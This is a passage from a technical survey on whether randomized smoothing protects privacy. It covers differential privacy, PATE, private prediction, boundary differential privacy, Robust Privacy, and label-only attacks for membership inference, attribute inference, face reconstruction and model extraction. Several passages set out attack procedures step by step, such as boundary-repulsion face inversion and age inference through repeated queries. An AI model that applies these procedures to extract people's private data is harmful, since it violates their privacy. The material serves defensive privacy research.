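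When they used LiRA on networks trained with Gaussian noise, the noise had almost no effect on the attack's success. At a 0.1% false positive rate, LiRA identified 8.3% of members on CIFAR-10, compared with 8.2% without noise, and 33.8% on CIFAR-100, compared with 34.2%. But they chose the noise scale for accuracy, and σ was only 0.01. At that scale, the certified radius could not exceed 0.04 with 100,000 noisy copies of an input. Smoothing typically uses noise at least ten times as strong, and none of these studies combined such noise with LiRA or gave the attacker the vote shares.

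## Does smoothing provide differential privacy?

The experiments on membership inference gave mixed results, and a better attack could always reveal more. A proof of differential privacy would be more reassuring, because it limits how much any attack can learn. Smoothing adds Gaussian noise, as many differentially private methods do, and its first certificates came from the theory of differential privacy. But its noise hides small changes to the query and guarantees nothing about the training records. The majority vote also removes most of the protection that the noise gives the query.

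### Neighboring inputs

A randomized procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighboring inputs D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

*Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (Papernot, Abadi and colleagues, 2016) applies this definition to machine learning by calling two training sets neighbors if they differ by one record. A small ε means that adding or changing the record has little effect on the probability of any outcome, and δ allows a small exception.

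The definition limits how well membership inference can work. Let S be the set of outputs for which an attacker calls a record a member. The probability on the left is then the attack's true positive rate, and the one on the right its false positive rate. If ε is 1 and δ is 0.00001, an attacker who wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members can find at most 0.27% of members. At ε = 3, the limit is 2.0%.

A differential privacy guarantee depends on what counts as a neighbor. If neighbors are training sets that differ by one record, the guarantee protects training records. If they are two similar photographs, it limits how much the output can reveal about which one the user sent, but it doesn't cover the training set.

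### PixelDP's database is the image

PixelDP uses neighbors of the second type. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) treats an image as the database and its pixels as the records. Two images are neighbors if the distance between them is at most L. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains the connection in the same way.

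The certificate starts from a network that adds noise and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each class. Write Aₖ(x) for the random score of class k. If the scores are (ε, δ)-differentially private for images within L of each other, then for any such neighbor x′,

E[Aₖ(x)] ≤ e^ε · E[Aₖ(x′)] + δ

This follows because the average of a score is the integral, over all thresholds t from 0 to 1, of the probability that the score exceeds t, and the definition limits how much each of those probabilities can change. An attacker who moves x to x′ can therefore lower the average score of the leading class k only to (E[Aₖ(x)] − δ)/e^ε, and can raise that of another class i only to e^ε · E[Aᵢ(x)] + δ. The label cannot change if

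E[Aₖ(x)] > e^(2ε) · E[Aᵢ(x)] + (1 + e^ε)δ

for every other class i.

For Gaussian noise on the pixels, the privacy condition holds with L = σε/√(2 ln(1.25/δ)), as long as ε is at most 1. When σ is 0.25 and the two leading classes have average scores of 99% and 1%, the best choice of ε and δ certifies a radius of about 0.14. The formula of Cohen and colleagues gives a radius of 0.58 for the same label probabilities, because it uses the exact shape of the Gaussian distribution rather than only the two privacy parameters.

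Lecuyer and colleagues were nonetheless the first to certify a network as large as Inception, an image classifier for ImageNet. They certified 60% of images to a radius of 0.1, but their method reduced ordinary accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. They added the noise in a small separate network in front of Inception, so they could keep most of the original model. Certifying an image typically took 300 noisy copies.

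They state that their training procedure does not make the training data differentially private. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) makes the same point about PixelDP. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls the two goals "orthogonal and compatible".

### Noise without a matching limit

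Noise hides a change only if the noise is large compared with the change. A differentially private method therefore needs a bound on its sensitivity, the largest change that replacing an input with its neighbor can cause before noise is added. When PixelDP adds noise directly to the pixels, it has this bound automatically, because moving an image by L moves the center of its noisy copies by L.

An operator who adds noise deeper in the network has to enforce a bound on sensitivity. Lecuyer and colleagues warn that training will otherwise strengthen the signal from the earlier layers until the noise no longer matters, which voids the guarantee. Yan and colleagues saw something similar in a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. When they added noise after the first attention block without bounding sensitivity, accuracy on house-number images stayed the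 same at every noise level because the network had learned to compensate for the noise. They could not certify anything in this setup.

Smoothing has the same gap for training records. The operator chooses σ based on how far an attacker might move an image and how much noise the network can tolerate, neither of which limits how much one record can change the base classifier f. Ordinary training doesn't limit this either, so one record could in principle change f's label at any number of inputs.

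### A memorized record that survives the noise

An artificial example shows how the guarantee fails. Suppose that f returns label 1 within a distance r of a particular CIFAR-10 image if that image was in the training set, and label 0 in all other cases. An attacker has the image and wants to know whether it was in the training set.

At σ = 0.25, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image typically has length 13.9 and rarely differs from that by more than 0.5. If r is 12, practically every noisy copy of the image lands outside the ball. Smoothing then hides the record, because the smoothed classifier g returns 0 whether or not the image was a member.

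If r is 15, fewer than one noisy copy in a billion lands outside the ball. A member gets label 1 almost every time and a non-member always gets label 0, so a single query is enough to tell them apart. This is true of the single-draw classifier, the voted classifier and g. The probability of label 1 is near 1 with the record and exactly 0 without it, so δ must be nearly 1, and a differential privacy guarantee with δ that large permits any leak.

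The attacker doesn't need an exact copy of the image. Smoothing shrinks the ball of radius 15 to radius √(15² − 13.9²), or about 5.7, and any query inside the smaller ball reveals membership. More noise would eliminate this ball, but one with a large enough original radius would remain.

Real networks don't memorize records in perfect balls, and the example does not show that smoothed networks usually leak this much. But differential privacy has to hold in the worst case. Training on noisy copies may also push a network to memorize records in a shape that survives smoothing. If a training image has the wrong label, this training trains f to return that label on copies about 13.9 away from the image, and where f learns to do so, smoothing preserves the memorized label.

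A record's membership can also leak if the record moves a flat boundary, because smoothing does not shift flat boundaries. Suppose that adding one record to the training set moves the boundary in the two-dimensional example from height 1 to height 1.1. The point (0, 1.05) then has label A if the record was a member and label B if it was not, and g gives the same labels as f at any σ.

The single-draw classifier blurs this difference. At σ = 0.25, it returns A at that point 58% of the time if the record was a member and 42% of the time if it was not. If someone could prove that the only effect any record has on the boundary is to shift it by at most 0.1, each answer would carry a privacy guarantee for the training data, but nobody has proved this for ordinary deep networks.

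### What averaging does to the query's privacy

Adding noise to the pixels gives the query some differential privacy, as long as the operator uses few noisy copies. Suppose an observer sees the classifier's answer and wants to know which of two images, 0.1 apart, the user sent. The observer's advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate of the best possible test.

With one noisy copy at σ = 0.25, the advantage is at most

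2Φ(0.1/(2 × 0.25)) − 1 ≈ 0.16

This limit holds for any network, because the label depends on the original image only through the noisy copy. Further computation on the copy can't add information about the original.

Averaging 100 copies partly cancels the noise, reducing its standard deviation to 0.025 per coordinate, so the two images are four standard deviations apart instead of 0.4. In general, averaging n copies multiplies the separation in standard deviations by √n. Yan and colleagues use the same ratio of distance to noise to measure privacy for a single copy.

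| Noisy copies | Largest possible advantage | Best guess between two equally likely images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.16 | 58% correct |
| 10 | 0.47 | 74% correct |
| 100 | 0.95 | 98% correct |
| 1,000 | above 0.999999 | almost always correct |

These limits apply to an observer who sees all the noisy copies. An observer who sees only the majority label may learn much less. But if a flat boundary runs halfway between the two images, a vote over 101 copies returns label A 95% of the time for one image and 5% for the other, an advantage of 0.89. The ideal smoothed classifier g is deterministic, so it always gives these two images different labels and the advantage is 1.

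Using more copies therefore makes the certificate larger and the answers more consistent, but weakens the query's differential privacy. Lecuyer and colleagues acknowledge that PixelDP's averaged score is not differentially private. Their certificate requires only that each noisy draw be differentially private, and they derive the average's stability from that property.

Far from any boundary, the vote gives nearby images the same label almost every time and reveals little about which one the user sent. This doesn't help with differential privacy, which has to cover every pair of neighbors, including pairs on opposite sides of a boundary. Robust Privacy, a definition covered in the next section, drops that requirement and starts from certified inputs. *Inference Privacy* (2024) instead uses a fixed radius within which an observer shouldn't be able to identify the query. It proposes adding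 noise either to the input or to the output, where the amount depends on how fast the model's output can change. Stronger privacy tends to make the answers less useful.

### Adding the noise where the record enters

To protect training records, the noise has to hide the effect of any single record, and differentially private training adds such noise at each step. Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2023) describe the standard version, DP-SGD, in *Augment then Smooth*. For each record in a batch, the program computes the gradient, the direction in which that record would move the network's weights. It shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length C to that length, sums the gradients, and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation proportional to C.

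One record can therefore change the sum by at most C, and the noise is large enough to hide a change of that size. An accounting method then adds up the privacy loss over all the steps. Once training ends, the guarantee covers everything anyone does with the network, including answering unlimited queries, publishing its weights, and smoothing it and publishing certified radii.

### Votes among separately trained models

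A majority vote can protect training records if the voting models were trained on different data. In Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), Papernot and colleagues split the training set into disjoint parts and train a separate "teacher" model on each. To label an input, they count the teachers' votes for each class, add random noise to the counts, and return the class with the highest noisy count.

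The noise is necessary because a close vote can depend on one teacher. If 125 teachers choose A and 124 choose B, a record that changes one teacher's vote can change the winner. But a record can affect only the teacher that trained on it, so the noise needs to hide a change of at most one in any count. Papernot and colleagues draw the noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/γ and prove that each answer is (2γ, 0)-differentially private.

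A smoothed classifier's vote looks similar, but every vote comes from the same network f, applied to a different noisy copy of the input. In the example with the ball of radius 15, one training record changes the count for label 1 from zero to nearly all of the copies, so noise scaled to a single vote would not hide the change.

PATE's accuracy depends on having enough data to split among the teachers. With 250 teachers, the average teacher was 83.9% accurate on MNIST and 83.2% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Their combined vote, with noise of scale 20 added, was 93.2% accurate on MNIST and 87.8% on SVHN.

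Each answer still weakens the privacy guarantee. With this amount of noise, a simple analysis gives an ε of 5.8 after 100 answers and about 26 after 1,000. After the 10,000 queries of a typical boundary search, the same formula gives about 150, which is far too high to guarantee any meaningful privacy.

Papernot and colleagues therefore don't let users query the teachers. They use the noisy votes to label a limited number of public images, train a "student" model on those, and release only the student. Its users can send as many queries as they like without further loss of privacy. On MNIST, the student reached 98.0% accuracy with 100 labels, compared with 99.2% for a model trained without privacy protection. On SVHN, it reached 90.7% with 1,000 labels, compared with 92.8%.

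The reported ε values for these students are 2.04 and 8.19, well below what the simple analysis gives, because an answer adds less to ε when the teachers agree strongly. These values depend on the private votes, so an operator would have to add noise to them before publishing them. The method also needs suitable unlabeled public data, which may be harder to find for medical records than for digits.

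### A budget for direct answers

Sometimes an operator wants to answer queries directly from the private data. *Privacy-preserving Prediction* (Dwork and Feldman, 2018) defines privacy for this setting, where users can access the model only through an interface. The definition requires the full record of queries and answers to be differentially private with respect to the training set.

Their basic method for two classes also trains r models on disjoint data, but it randomizes the choice of label instead of adding noise to the counts. If v is the number of votes for label 1 minus the number for label 0, the interface returns label 1 with probability

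e^(εv/2)/(1 + e^(εv/2))

One training record can change one vote, which changes v by at most 2 and the log-odds of the answer by at most ε. Suppose ε is 1 and 27 models vote 18 to 9. The interface returns the losing label 1.1% of the time. If changing one record makes the vote 17 to 10, this rises to 2.9%, which is just under the factor of e that the guarantee allows.

Dwork and Feldman's method needs 6 ln(4/α)/ε models to keep the total error below a target α, which is 27 models for an error of 5% and an ε of 1. They prove that for a single answer, the method needs close to the minimum total amount of data when some classifier in the family fits the labels perfectly. Otherwise, it can need much more data than the known lower bound.

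Answering many queries privately requires many models. By the standard composition theorem, the total ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries, as long as the ε of each answer is small. To keep the total ε at 1 over 10,000 queries, with δ at 0.00001, each answer can have an ε of only about 0.002. At an error of 5%, the operator would then need about 13,000 models, each with its own training data.

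*Private Prediction via Shrinkage* (Yan, 2026) reduces this privacy loss by limiting it mainly to hard queries, on which the models split about evenly. When most of the models agree, no single record can change the outcome, so a technique that compares the vote with noisy thresholds can answer many such queries with little privacy loss. But an attacker could send only hard queries, and almost all the queries in a boundary search are hard.

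Yan solves this by limiting the number of hard queries. The algorithm answers each one with a random label and afterwards considers only classifiers that agree with that label. If the attacker fixed the queries in advance, each random label has an even chance of ruling out at least half of the remaining ways to label them. The number of hard queries therefore grows only logarithmically with the total number of queries, and after that the remaining classifiers agree on every query that is left.

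For queries fixed in advance, the required training data therefore grows roughly with the 3.5th power of the logarithm of the number of queries. For very large numbers of queries, this is much slower than growth with the square root. However, a boundary search chooses each query based on the earlier answers. For such adaptive attackers, Yan proves the result only for classifiers with a flat boundary, and the amount of data grows with d^5.5, where d is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, that factor alone exceeds 10¹⁹. The result is an advance in theory, but an operator could not use it for images. Queries drawn at random from the same source as the training data are much easier, and an earlier method can answer any number of them with a fixed amount of data.

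### Randomized answers near the boundary

Despite its name, boundary differential privacy addresses a different threat, model extraction, in which an attacker trains a copy of a model from its answers. Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019), who designed it in *BDPL*, argue there and in *Protecting Decision Boundary* that answers near the decision boundary need the most protection because many extraction attacks send carefully chosen queries there.

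The defense is a layer added to the output of a two-class model. The operator chooses a distance Δ and treats every query within Δ of the model's decision boundary as sensitive. Given two sensitive queries and their published labels, an attacker should be almost unable to tell whether the true labels match. Formally, the odds that the true labels match must lie between e^(−ε) and e^ε.

1. If the same query has come in before, the layer returns the stored answer.

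2. Otherwise, it moves the query by Δ up and down along each coordinate and checks whether the model's label changes. This takes 2d extra runs of the model, or 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image.

3. If no label changes, the layer returns the true label. If one does, it returns the true label with probability 1/2 + √(e^(2ε) − 1)/(2 + 2e^ε) and the other label otherwise, then stores the answer.

The layer returns the true label of a sensitive query 53.5% of the time at ε = 0.01, the setting in the main experiments, and 78% of the time at ε = 0.64.

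Zheng and colleagues tested the layer on a mushroom dataset and a census dataset, using logistic regression and a small neural network. They measured how often the attacker's copy agreed with the original model on sensitive queries. With Δ at 1/8 and ε at 0.01, the layer lowered this rate by up to 12%. After 20,000 queries, over 80% of answers were correct in three of the four combinations of model and dataset. Randomly flipping labels everywhere was less effective. When they matched the two defenses on overall agreement, the copy agreed with the original on sensitive queries 5–7% less often under the boundary layer.

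They claim that the attacker can't locate the boundary more precisely than the zone allows, however many queries the attacker makes. But their definition compares only two answers at a time. Stored answers also have the same weakness as noise seeded by the input, because a slightly different query gets a new random answer. At ε = 0.01, an attacker can learn the true label in a small region with a 1% error rate from about 1,080 slightly different queries, by the same calculation as for repeated queries to a smoothed classifier.

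Later work supports this concern. *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023) reports that, without the stored answers, the layer could not stop a newer extraction attack. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020) notes that an attacker's copy could match close to 90% of the original's predictions after many queries, and criticizes Zheng and colleagues for not discussing how to set the privacy budget.

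Even if the guarantee held for any number of queries, it would protect the owner's model and not the people in the training set, because its definition compares pairs of neighboring queries while holding the model fixed. A record that changes the label of a region wider than the zone would still be detectable, since the layer returns true labels outside the zone. The randomized answers might make a record's boundary distance harder to measure, but the definition does not limit what those measurements reveal about membership.

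### Private training combined with smoothing

An operator who wants a robustness certificate and privacy for the training data can train privately and then smooth the result. Smoothing does not weaken the privacy guarantee, but the certificates may be poor. Wu and colleagues found that networks from standard private training handled noisy images badly, as do networks from ordinary training on clean images.

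If the usual remedy, training on noisy copies, treated each copy as a separate record, an image with many copies could influence the weights many times over. DP-CERT, the method Wu and colleagues propose, averages the gradients of the original image and all its copies, then clips the average to a maximum length of C. The image and its copies together then have no more influence than one record has in standard private training, so the privacy guarantee stays the same.

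The DP-CERT experiments used a total ε of 3 and a δ of 0.00001. The model for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST was a small network trained from scratch, and the model for CIFAR-10 was a small transformer pretrained on ImageNet and then adapted. The table gives results for σ = 0.25, with certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25.

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy without smoothing | CIFAR-10 certified | Fashion-MNIST certified | MNIST certified |
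| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, not private | 94.8% | 9.5% | 55.5% | 83.6% |
| Standard private | 89.7% | 3.3% | 53.2% | 88.3% |
| DP-CERT, noisy copies | 87.6% | 41.8% | 75.8% | 95.7% |
| DP-CERT, adversarial copies | 87.9% | 44.3% | 75.9% | 96.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the noisy copies lowered ordinary accuracy by about two percentage points and raised certified accuracy more than twelvefold. Adversarial copies gave similar results but took much more computation, so Wu and colleagues recommend against them. DP-CERT certified up to 2.5 times as many CIFAR-10 images as the best earlier method that combined the two guarantees, although the figures for the earlier methods come from another paper.

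The table overstates how well DP-CERT compares with non-private training, because the non-private network was not trained on noisy images. Measuring how much privacy reduces certified accuracy would require comparing DP-CERT with a non-private network trained on noisy images.

An ε of 3 also allows some leakage. It limits an attacker to identifying about 2% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate, but by itself it would allow an average success rate of up to 95%. For the CIFAR-10 network, the guarantee covers only the CIFAR-10 images, not the ImageNet images used to pretrain the transformer.

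*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) analyzes noise in training and noise on the query together. It considers an attacker who tampers with the training data so that a later change to an input triggers a wrong label. The certificate has to cover changes to both the training set and the query, so the paper treats DP-SGD followed by Gaussian noise on the input as one random procedure. The training noise limits the effect of the altered records, and the input noise limits the effect of the trigger.

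## What can smoothing hide about the queried input?

Suppose a health service's model labels a customer "high risk" and an insurer learns the label. If the insurer also knows the customer's other details and how the model behaves, the label may reveal the customer's approximate age. Robust Privacy, a definition from 2026, limits such inferences, but only for records far enough from the decision boundary that all similar records get the same label.

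### One label for a whole neighborhood

An input x has (R, α)-Robust Privacy if, with probability at least 1 − α, the classifier gives the same label to x and every input less than R away from it. The certification procedure of Cohen and colleagues provides such an R for the ideal smoothed classifier g, with α being the chance that unlucky sampling produces too large a radius.

The developers of Robust Privacy describe the protection as a game.

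1. An observer picks any input x′ within R of x.
2. A fair coin decides whether the classifier receives x or x′, and the observer sees the label.
3. The observer guesses which input the classifier received.

If x and x′ have the same label, the label gives no information about the coin, and the observer is right half the time. If their labels differ, the observer may always be right, but this happens with probability at most α. The chance of a correct guess is therefore at most

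(1 − α)/2 + α = 1/2 + α/2

The same argument applied to wrong guesses shows that the chance is at least 1/2 − α/2. With α at 0.01, the observer is right at most 50.5% of the time. This holds even for an observer who knows the whole model, because the label doesn't depend on which of the two inputs the user sent.

The definition of Robust Privacy does not require noise. In the two-dimensional example, the base classifier f already gives the origin (1, 0)-Robust Privacy. Smoothing does not move a straight boundary, so it adds no privacy here, although the developers describe the method as pushing the boundary away from the queried input.

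### From a record to a person's age

The guarantee also applies to a single sensitive attribute. If two records differ only in age, the distance between them is the difference in age. So if a 45-year-old's record has a radius of 10 years, every age between 35 and 55 gives the same label when the other details stay fixed. In general, if the radius is R, the label is compatible with an interval of length at least 2R around the true value, unless the range of possible values cuts the interval short.

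The developers tested this on a dataset of 100,000 medical insurance records, 36.78% of which belong to high-risk patients. They trained a model made of decision trees to predict which patients are high-risk, and it classified every test record correctly. The attacker knows everything about a patient except age, and sees that the model labels the patient high-risk. To narrow down the age, the attacker submits the same record with different ages and finds the youngest that still gets this label. A binary search from 0 to a fixed upper end of 60 takes about 13 queries to reach the chosen precision of 0.01 years.

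| Noise scale σ | Noisy copies | Median certified radius | Median compatible interval | Accuracy | Abstentions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No smoothing | none | none | 23.50 years | 100% | none |
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 4.97 | 23.42 years | 99.86% | 0.03% |
| 1.0 | 1,000 | 13.10 | 28.37 years | 81.95% | 8.12% |
| 1.0 | 5,000 | 14.06 | 29.96 years | 84.21% | 3.63% |

At the strongest setting, smoothing lengthened the median age interval by about six and a half years. If all ages in the interval were equally likely, an attacker who guessed its midpoint would be off by 7.5 years on average instead of 5.9. But the model mislabeled or declined to label about one patient in six. A model that labeled nobody high-risk would be right 63% of the time, and its label would reveal nothing about age. A middle setting, with σ at 0.6 and 5,000 copies, gave an interval of 27.73 years and 92.86% accuracy.

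The certified radius is a poor measure of what smoothing adds. At σ = 0.1, the median radius was 4.97, yet the median interval was slightly shorter than without smoothing. The radius was large because these patients were already far from the boundary before smoothing.

The experiment also measured only positive labels. With a patient's other details fixed, the positive and negative intervals together cover the whole range from 0 to 60. A median positive interval of 23.50 years starts at age 36.5, and one of 29.96 years starts at about 30. If smoothing moves the boundary from 36.5 to 30, a positive label fits more ages, but a negative label fits fewer and so reveals more about age. The test also included only patients whom both the base model and the smoothed model labeled positive, which excludes anyone whose label turned negative because the boundary moved the other way.

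A longer interval can result from wrong answers. In another test of Robust Privacy, a classifier was meant to give a recommendation only to people whose body mass index exceeded a threshold. With smoothing at σ = 3, some people below the threshold also got the recommendation, so receiving it no longer proved that a person was above the threshold. This effect was larger with fewer noisy copies and a looser α, and the developers caution that it reflects a trade-off, not a stronger guarantee.

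### What the extra copies contributed

In the age experiment, using more copies seemed to improve both privacy and accuracy. At σ = 0.1, increasing the copies from 1,000 to 5,000 raised the median radius from 4.15 to 4.97. But the maximum radius that can be certified also rises with the number of copies. With α at 0.01, a unanimous vote certifies at most 2.60σ with 1,000 copies and 3.11σ with 5,000.

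The developers standardized the features, so σ = 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation, and the two limits are 0.260 and 0.311 standard deviations. A radius of 4.15 would be impossible in those units, so the reported values must be in years. Both values match the limits almost exactly if the standard deviation of age is about 16 years. So all the noisy copies for the median patient agreed in both tests, and the radius grew only because a larger sample allows a tighter estimate.

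The same explanation fits the results at σ = 1.0, where the radii are well below the limits. If about 82% of a patient's noisy copies get the leading label, the certified radius is about 13 years with 1,000 copies and about 14 with 5,000, close to the reported medians. The boundary of g doesn't depend on the number of copies, so the region that shares a patient's label was the same size in both cases.

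Abstentions may explain much of the remaining improvement. Extra copies reduced the abstention rate by 4.5 percentage points. Accuracy rose by half as much, as one would expect if abstentions counted as errors and the model then labeled half of these borderline patients correctly. Abstentions also shorten the measured interval, because the attacker searches for a positive answer and an abstention is not one. If the boundary were flat and perpendicular to the age axis, the model would usually abstain within about 1.5 years of it with 1,000 copies and 0.7 years with 5,000. That 0.8-year difference would account for half of the 1.6-year increase in the median interval.

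### Where the guarantee runs out

An input close to the boundary of g gets almost no protection. If its radius is 0.1 years, the label is only guaranteed to hide age differences of about a month. If the procedure abstains, the input has no certified radius, and the abstention can reveal more than a label would. Under the same assumption of a flat boundary perpendicular to age, if the model abstains with 1,000 copies, the patient probably belongs to an age band about 3 years wide, whereas a positive label was compatible with a median of 28 years.

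Abstentions can also let an observer exceed the 50.5% limit for inputs inside the certified radius, because the proof assumes that the user receives g's label. For a patient with the median radius at σ = 1.0, with 5,000 copies and a flat boundary, the model would almost never abstain on the patient's record, but it would abstain about a third of the time on a record at the edge of the certified neighborhood nearest the boundary. An observer who guesses the second record after an abstention and the first otherwise would be correct about 67% of the time.

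Always returning a label avoids this problem if each answer uses as many copies as the certificate did. If an operator certified with 100,000 copies but answered with 101, the vote at the edge of the neighborhood would be nearly a coin toss, and by the same calculation the observer could be right about 73% of the time.

The game allows one label, but the argument extends to several. If a patient submits several records over the years, each label hides age differences smaller than that record's radius. Together, the labels are guaranteed to hide only differences smaller than the smallest radius, so one record near the boundary can undo the protection of all the others. The failure probabilities also add up.

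People could reveal private information by experimenting to see what would change their result. Suppose a model returns "high risk" when a patient's age plus half their blood pressure exceeds 130. A patient enters a blood pressure of 140 and is not labeled high risk, then enters 142 and is. An observer who knows the model and sees both blood pressures and both results can work out that the patient is between 59 and 60. Smoothing does not prevent this, because the model's boundary is flat.

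An attacker can also query the model with invented records, as in the age experiment. Repeating those queries averages out the noise and locates the boundary of g, which gives the two ends of the compatible interval. Robust Privacy hides where the patient is within that interval but does not hide the interval itself.

### Reconstructing a face from labels

Model inversion is a different threat, in which the attacker tries to reconstruct a typical training example of some class. If the classifier recognizes faces, each class is a person, and the attacker may know only the person's name. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (Kahla, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first such attack to use only hard labels.

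The attacker trains an image generator on public photographs of other people. The generator turns a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a face, and small changes to the vector produce similar faces. The attack searches among latent vectors because a search among raw pixels would mostly find meaningless patterns.

1. It generates random faces until the classifier gives one of them the target person's label.
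2. It picks 32 random points on a sphere around the current latent vector, initially with a radius of 2, and queries the classifier with the 32 faces they produce.
3. If some of the faces get another label, it averages the directions in which those faces lie and moves the vector the opposite way. It undoes the move if the new face loses the target label.
4. If all 32 faces get the target label, it saves the current vector and makes the sphere 30% larger.

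The attack repeats these last operations until it has spent 1,000 rounds on one radius without success, then returns the last saved vector. Unlike HopSkipJump, it moves away from the boundary, on the assumption that the point deepest inside a class looks most like the person. Kahla and colleagues prove that for a linear model, the estimated direction approaches the ideal one as the sphere grows. For curved boundaries, enlarging the sphere improves the estimate only up to a certain size.

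A reconstruction counted as a success if a second face-recognition network recognized the right person. The attack succeeded for 75.67% of 300 people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and needed 10,000 to 16,000 queries per person. The best white-box attack succeeded for 82%. When the sphere had reached a radius of 2, the current face was recognizable for 23% of the people. At a radius of 12.55, it was recognizable for 80% of those for whom the attack got that far. Success fell to 46% when the public photographs used to train the generator came from a different face collection.

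### Smoothing against face reconstruction

The Robust Privacy paper tested this attack on 100 people from CelebA, using the settings that Kahla and colleagues recommend. The target network, FaceNet64, recognized 1,000 people. The smoothed version returned the majority label of 10 or 100 noisy copies of the input and never abstained, so the attack could not fail merely because the classifier gave no answer. The table compares smoothing with 100 copies to two other defenses.

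| Defense | Accuracy | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 73% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.03 | 100% | 44% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.05 | 98.4% | 21% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.06 | 95.0% | 17% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.08 | 81.6% | 8% |
| Differentially private training, least noise | 97.3% | 44% |
| Differentially private training, more noise | 61.7% | 17% |
| Randomized response, p = 0.95 | 95.4% | 71% |

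At σ = 0.1, the attack's success fell to 4%. Effects this large are well beyond what chance would produce with 100 people. Smoothing also had the best balance of accuracy and protection.

The theorem doesn't explain them, however. It concerns an observer who doesn't know which input the classifier received, whereas an inversion attacker creates every input image and is trying to extract information held in the network. The developers argue that a constant label around each image removes the local changes the attack follows, but the certified neighborhoods are tiny compared with the changes the attack makes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 100 copies at σ = 0.1 and α = 0.01 can certify a radius of at most 0.17. Spread over the 12,288 values of a 64 by 64 color image, that is less than half an intensity step per value. Moving a latent vector by 2 almost certainly changes a face by more than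 that. A constant label wouldn't stop this attack anyway, because the attack responds by enlarging the sphere.

A more likely explanation is that noise changes the labels of generated faces more often than those of real photographs. At σ = 0.1, the noise vector added to each image has a typical length of 11. A generated face may resemble the target person only weakly, so its noisy copies could easily get another label. The attack might then fail to find a first face with the target label, or it might move toward a region where faces no longer resemble the person. Counting how many of the 100 searches found a first face would help distinguish these possibilities.

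At σ = 0.08, going from 10 to 100 copies lowered the attack's success from 12% to 8% and raised accuracy from 78.3% to 81.6%. Chance could explain a four-person difference in attack success, but the developers report the same pattern at other noise scales. Maho and colleagues found the opposite for boundary searches, where fewer copies gave more protection. This suggests that smoothing protects the faces by changing the regions rather than by making answers near their edges unpredictable.

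An attacker who knew about the smoothing could retune the attack, since its recommended settings were chosen for networks without noise. The attacker could start from many more generated faces, use wider spheres with more than 32 probes, or enlarge the sphere when most of the probes, rather than all, get the target label. Kahla and colleagues found that more probes per round help when the attacker can make many queries. Until someone tests such changes, the 4% and 21% figures apply only to the attack with its standard settings.

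Other inversion attacks don't search the neighborhood of a single image. *Unstoppable Attack* (2023) has the target classifier label a set of public images, then trains a diffusion model to generate images from those labels, which can reconstruct a class without further search. Smoothing would interfere with this only if it changed many of the public images' labels. *Label-only Model Inversion Attack* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) uses the classifier's error rate to estimate the median distance from a set of records to the boundary. It converts this distance into artificial confidence scores and trains a second network to reconstruct records from those scores. Smoothing can change the distance, but an attacker can still estimate it for the smoothed classifier.

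### How fair were the comparisons?

The accuracy figures come from 1,000 CelebA photographs, one for each person the network recognizes. The unprotected network identified all of them correctly, which would be less surprising if it had trained on those photographs. The description of the experiment doesn't specify whether it had. If so, the figures overstate how well the smoothed network would recognize new photographs. They would also put private training at a disadvantage, because it is designed to prevent the memorization that raises accuracy on training images.

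Private training offered no meaningful guarantee in this comparison, because its ε ranged from 3.25 million to 115 million. The developers acknowledge this and argue that stronger noise would mainly have reduced accuracy further. The comparison is therefore between smoothing and training with clipped gradients and very little noise. It doesn't show how smoothing compares with training that has a meaningful differential privacy guarantee.

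Even a small ε might not prevent an attacker from reconstructing a face, because the usual definition of differential privacy protects one record at a time. CelebA has about 20 photographs of each person. If ε is 1 for a single photograph, it is 20 for all 20, which is too weak a guarantee to be useful. An operator who wanted to hide what a person looks like would have to treat all photographs of that person as one record.

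Randomized response returns the true label with probability p and a random other label the rest of the time. With p at 0.95, all 32 probes in a round get their true labels 19% of the time. The attack can try up to 1,000 rounds at each radius, so it soon gets a round without errors. This may be why the attack's success rate fell only from 73% to 71%. With p at 0.65, the lowest value in the test, the chance of a round without errors is about one in a million. But the attacker could send each query ten times and recover the true label more than 99.9% of the time.

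Unlike Robust Privacy, randomized response gives a privacy guarantee for every possible input, including those on the boundary. With 1,000 classes and p at 0.95, a single answer has an ε of 9.9 for any change in the query, which is weak protection. Repeated answers weaken it further.

### Copying the model

The developers also tested whether smoothing prevents model extraction. They ran DisGUIDE, an extraction attack that needs only hard labels, against a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, with the same noise scales and numbers of copies as in the face experiment.

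More noise made both the attacker's copy of the model and the original less accurate. Reducing the number of noisy copies of the input from 100 to 10 also tended to do so. The developers conclude that at least part of the protection came from damage to the original model. An extraction attacker spreads queries over the whole input space and learns the general pattern of the answers, which a useful classifier has to provide. The developers consider extraction outside the scope of Robust Privacy and suggest limiting the number of queries instead.

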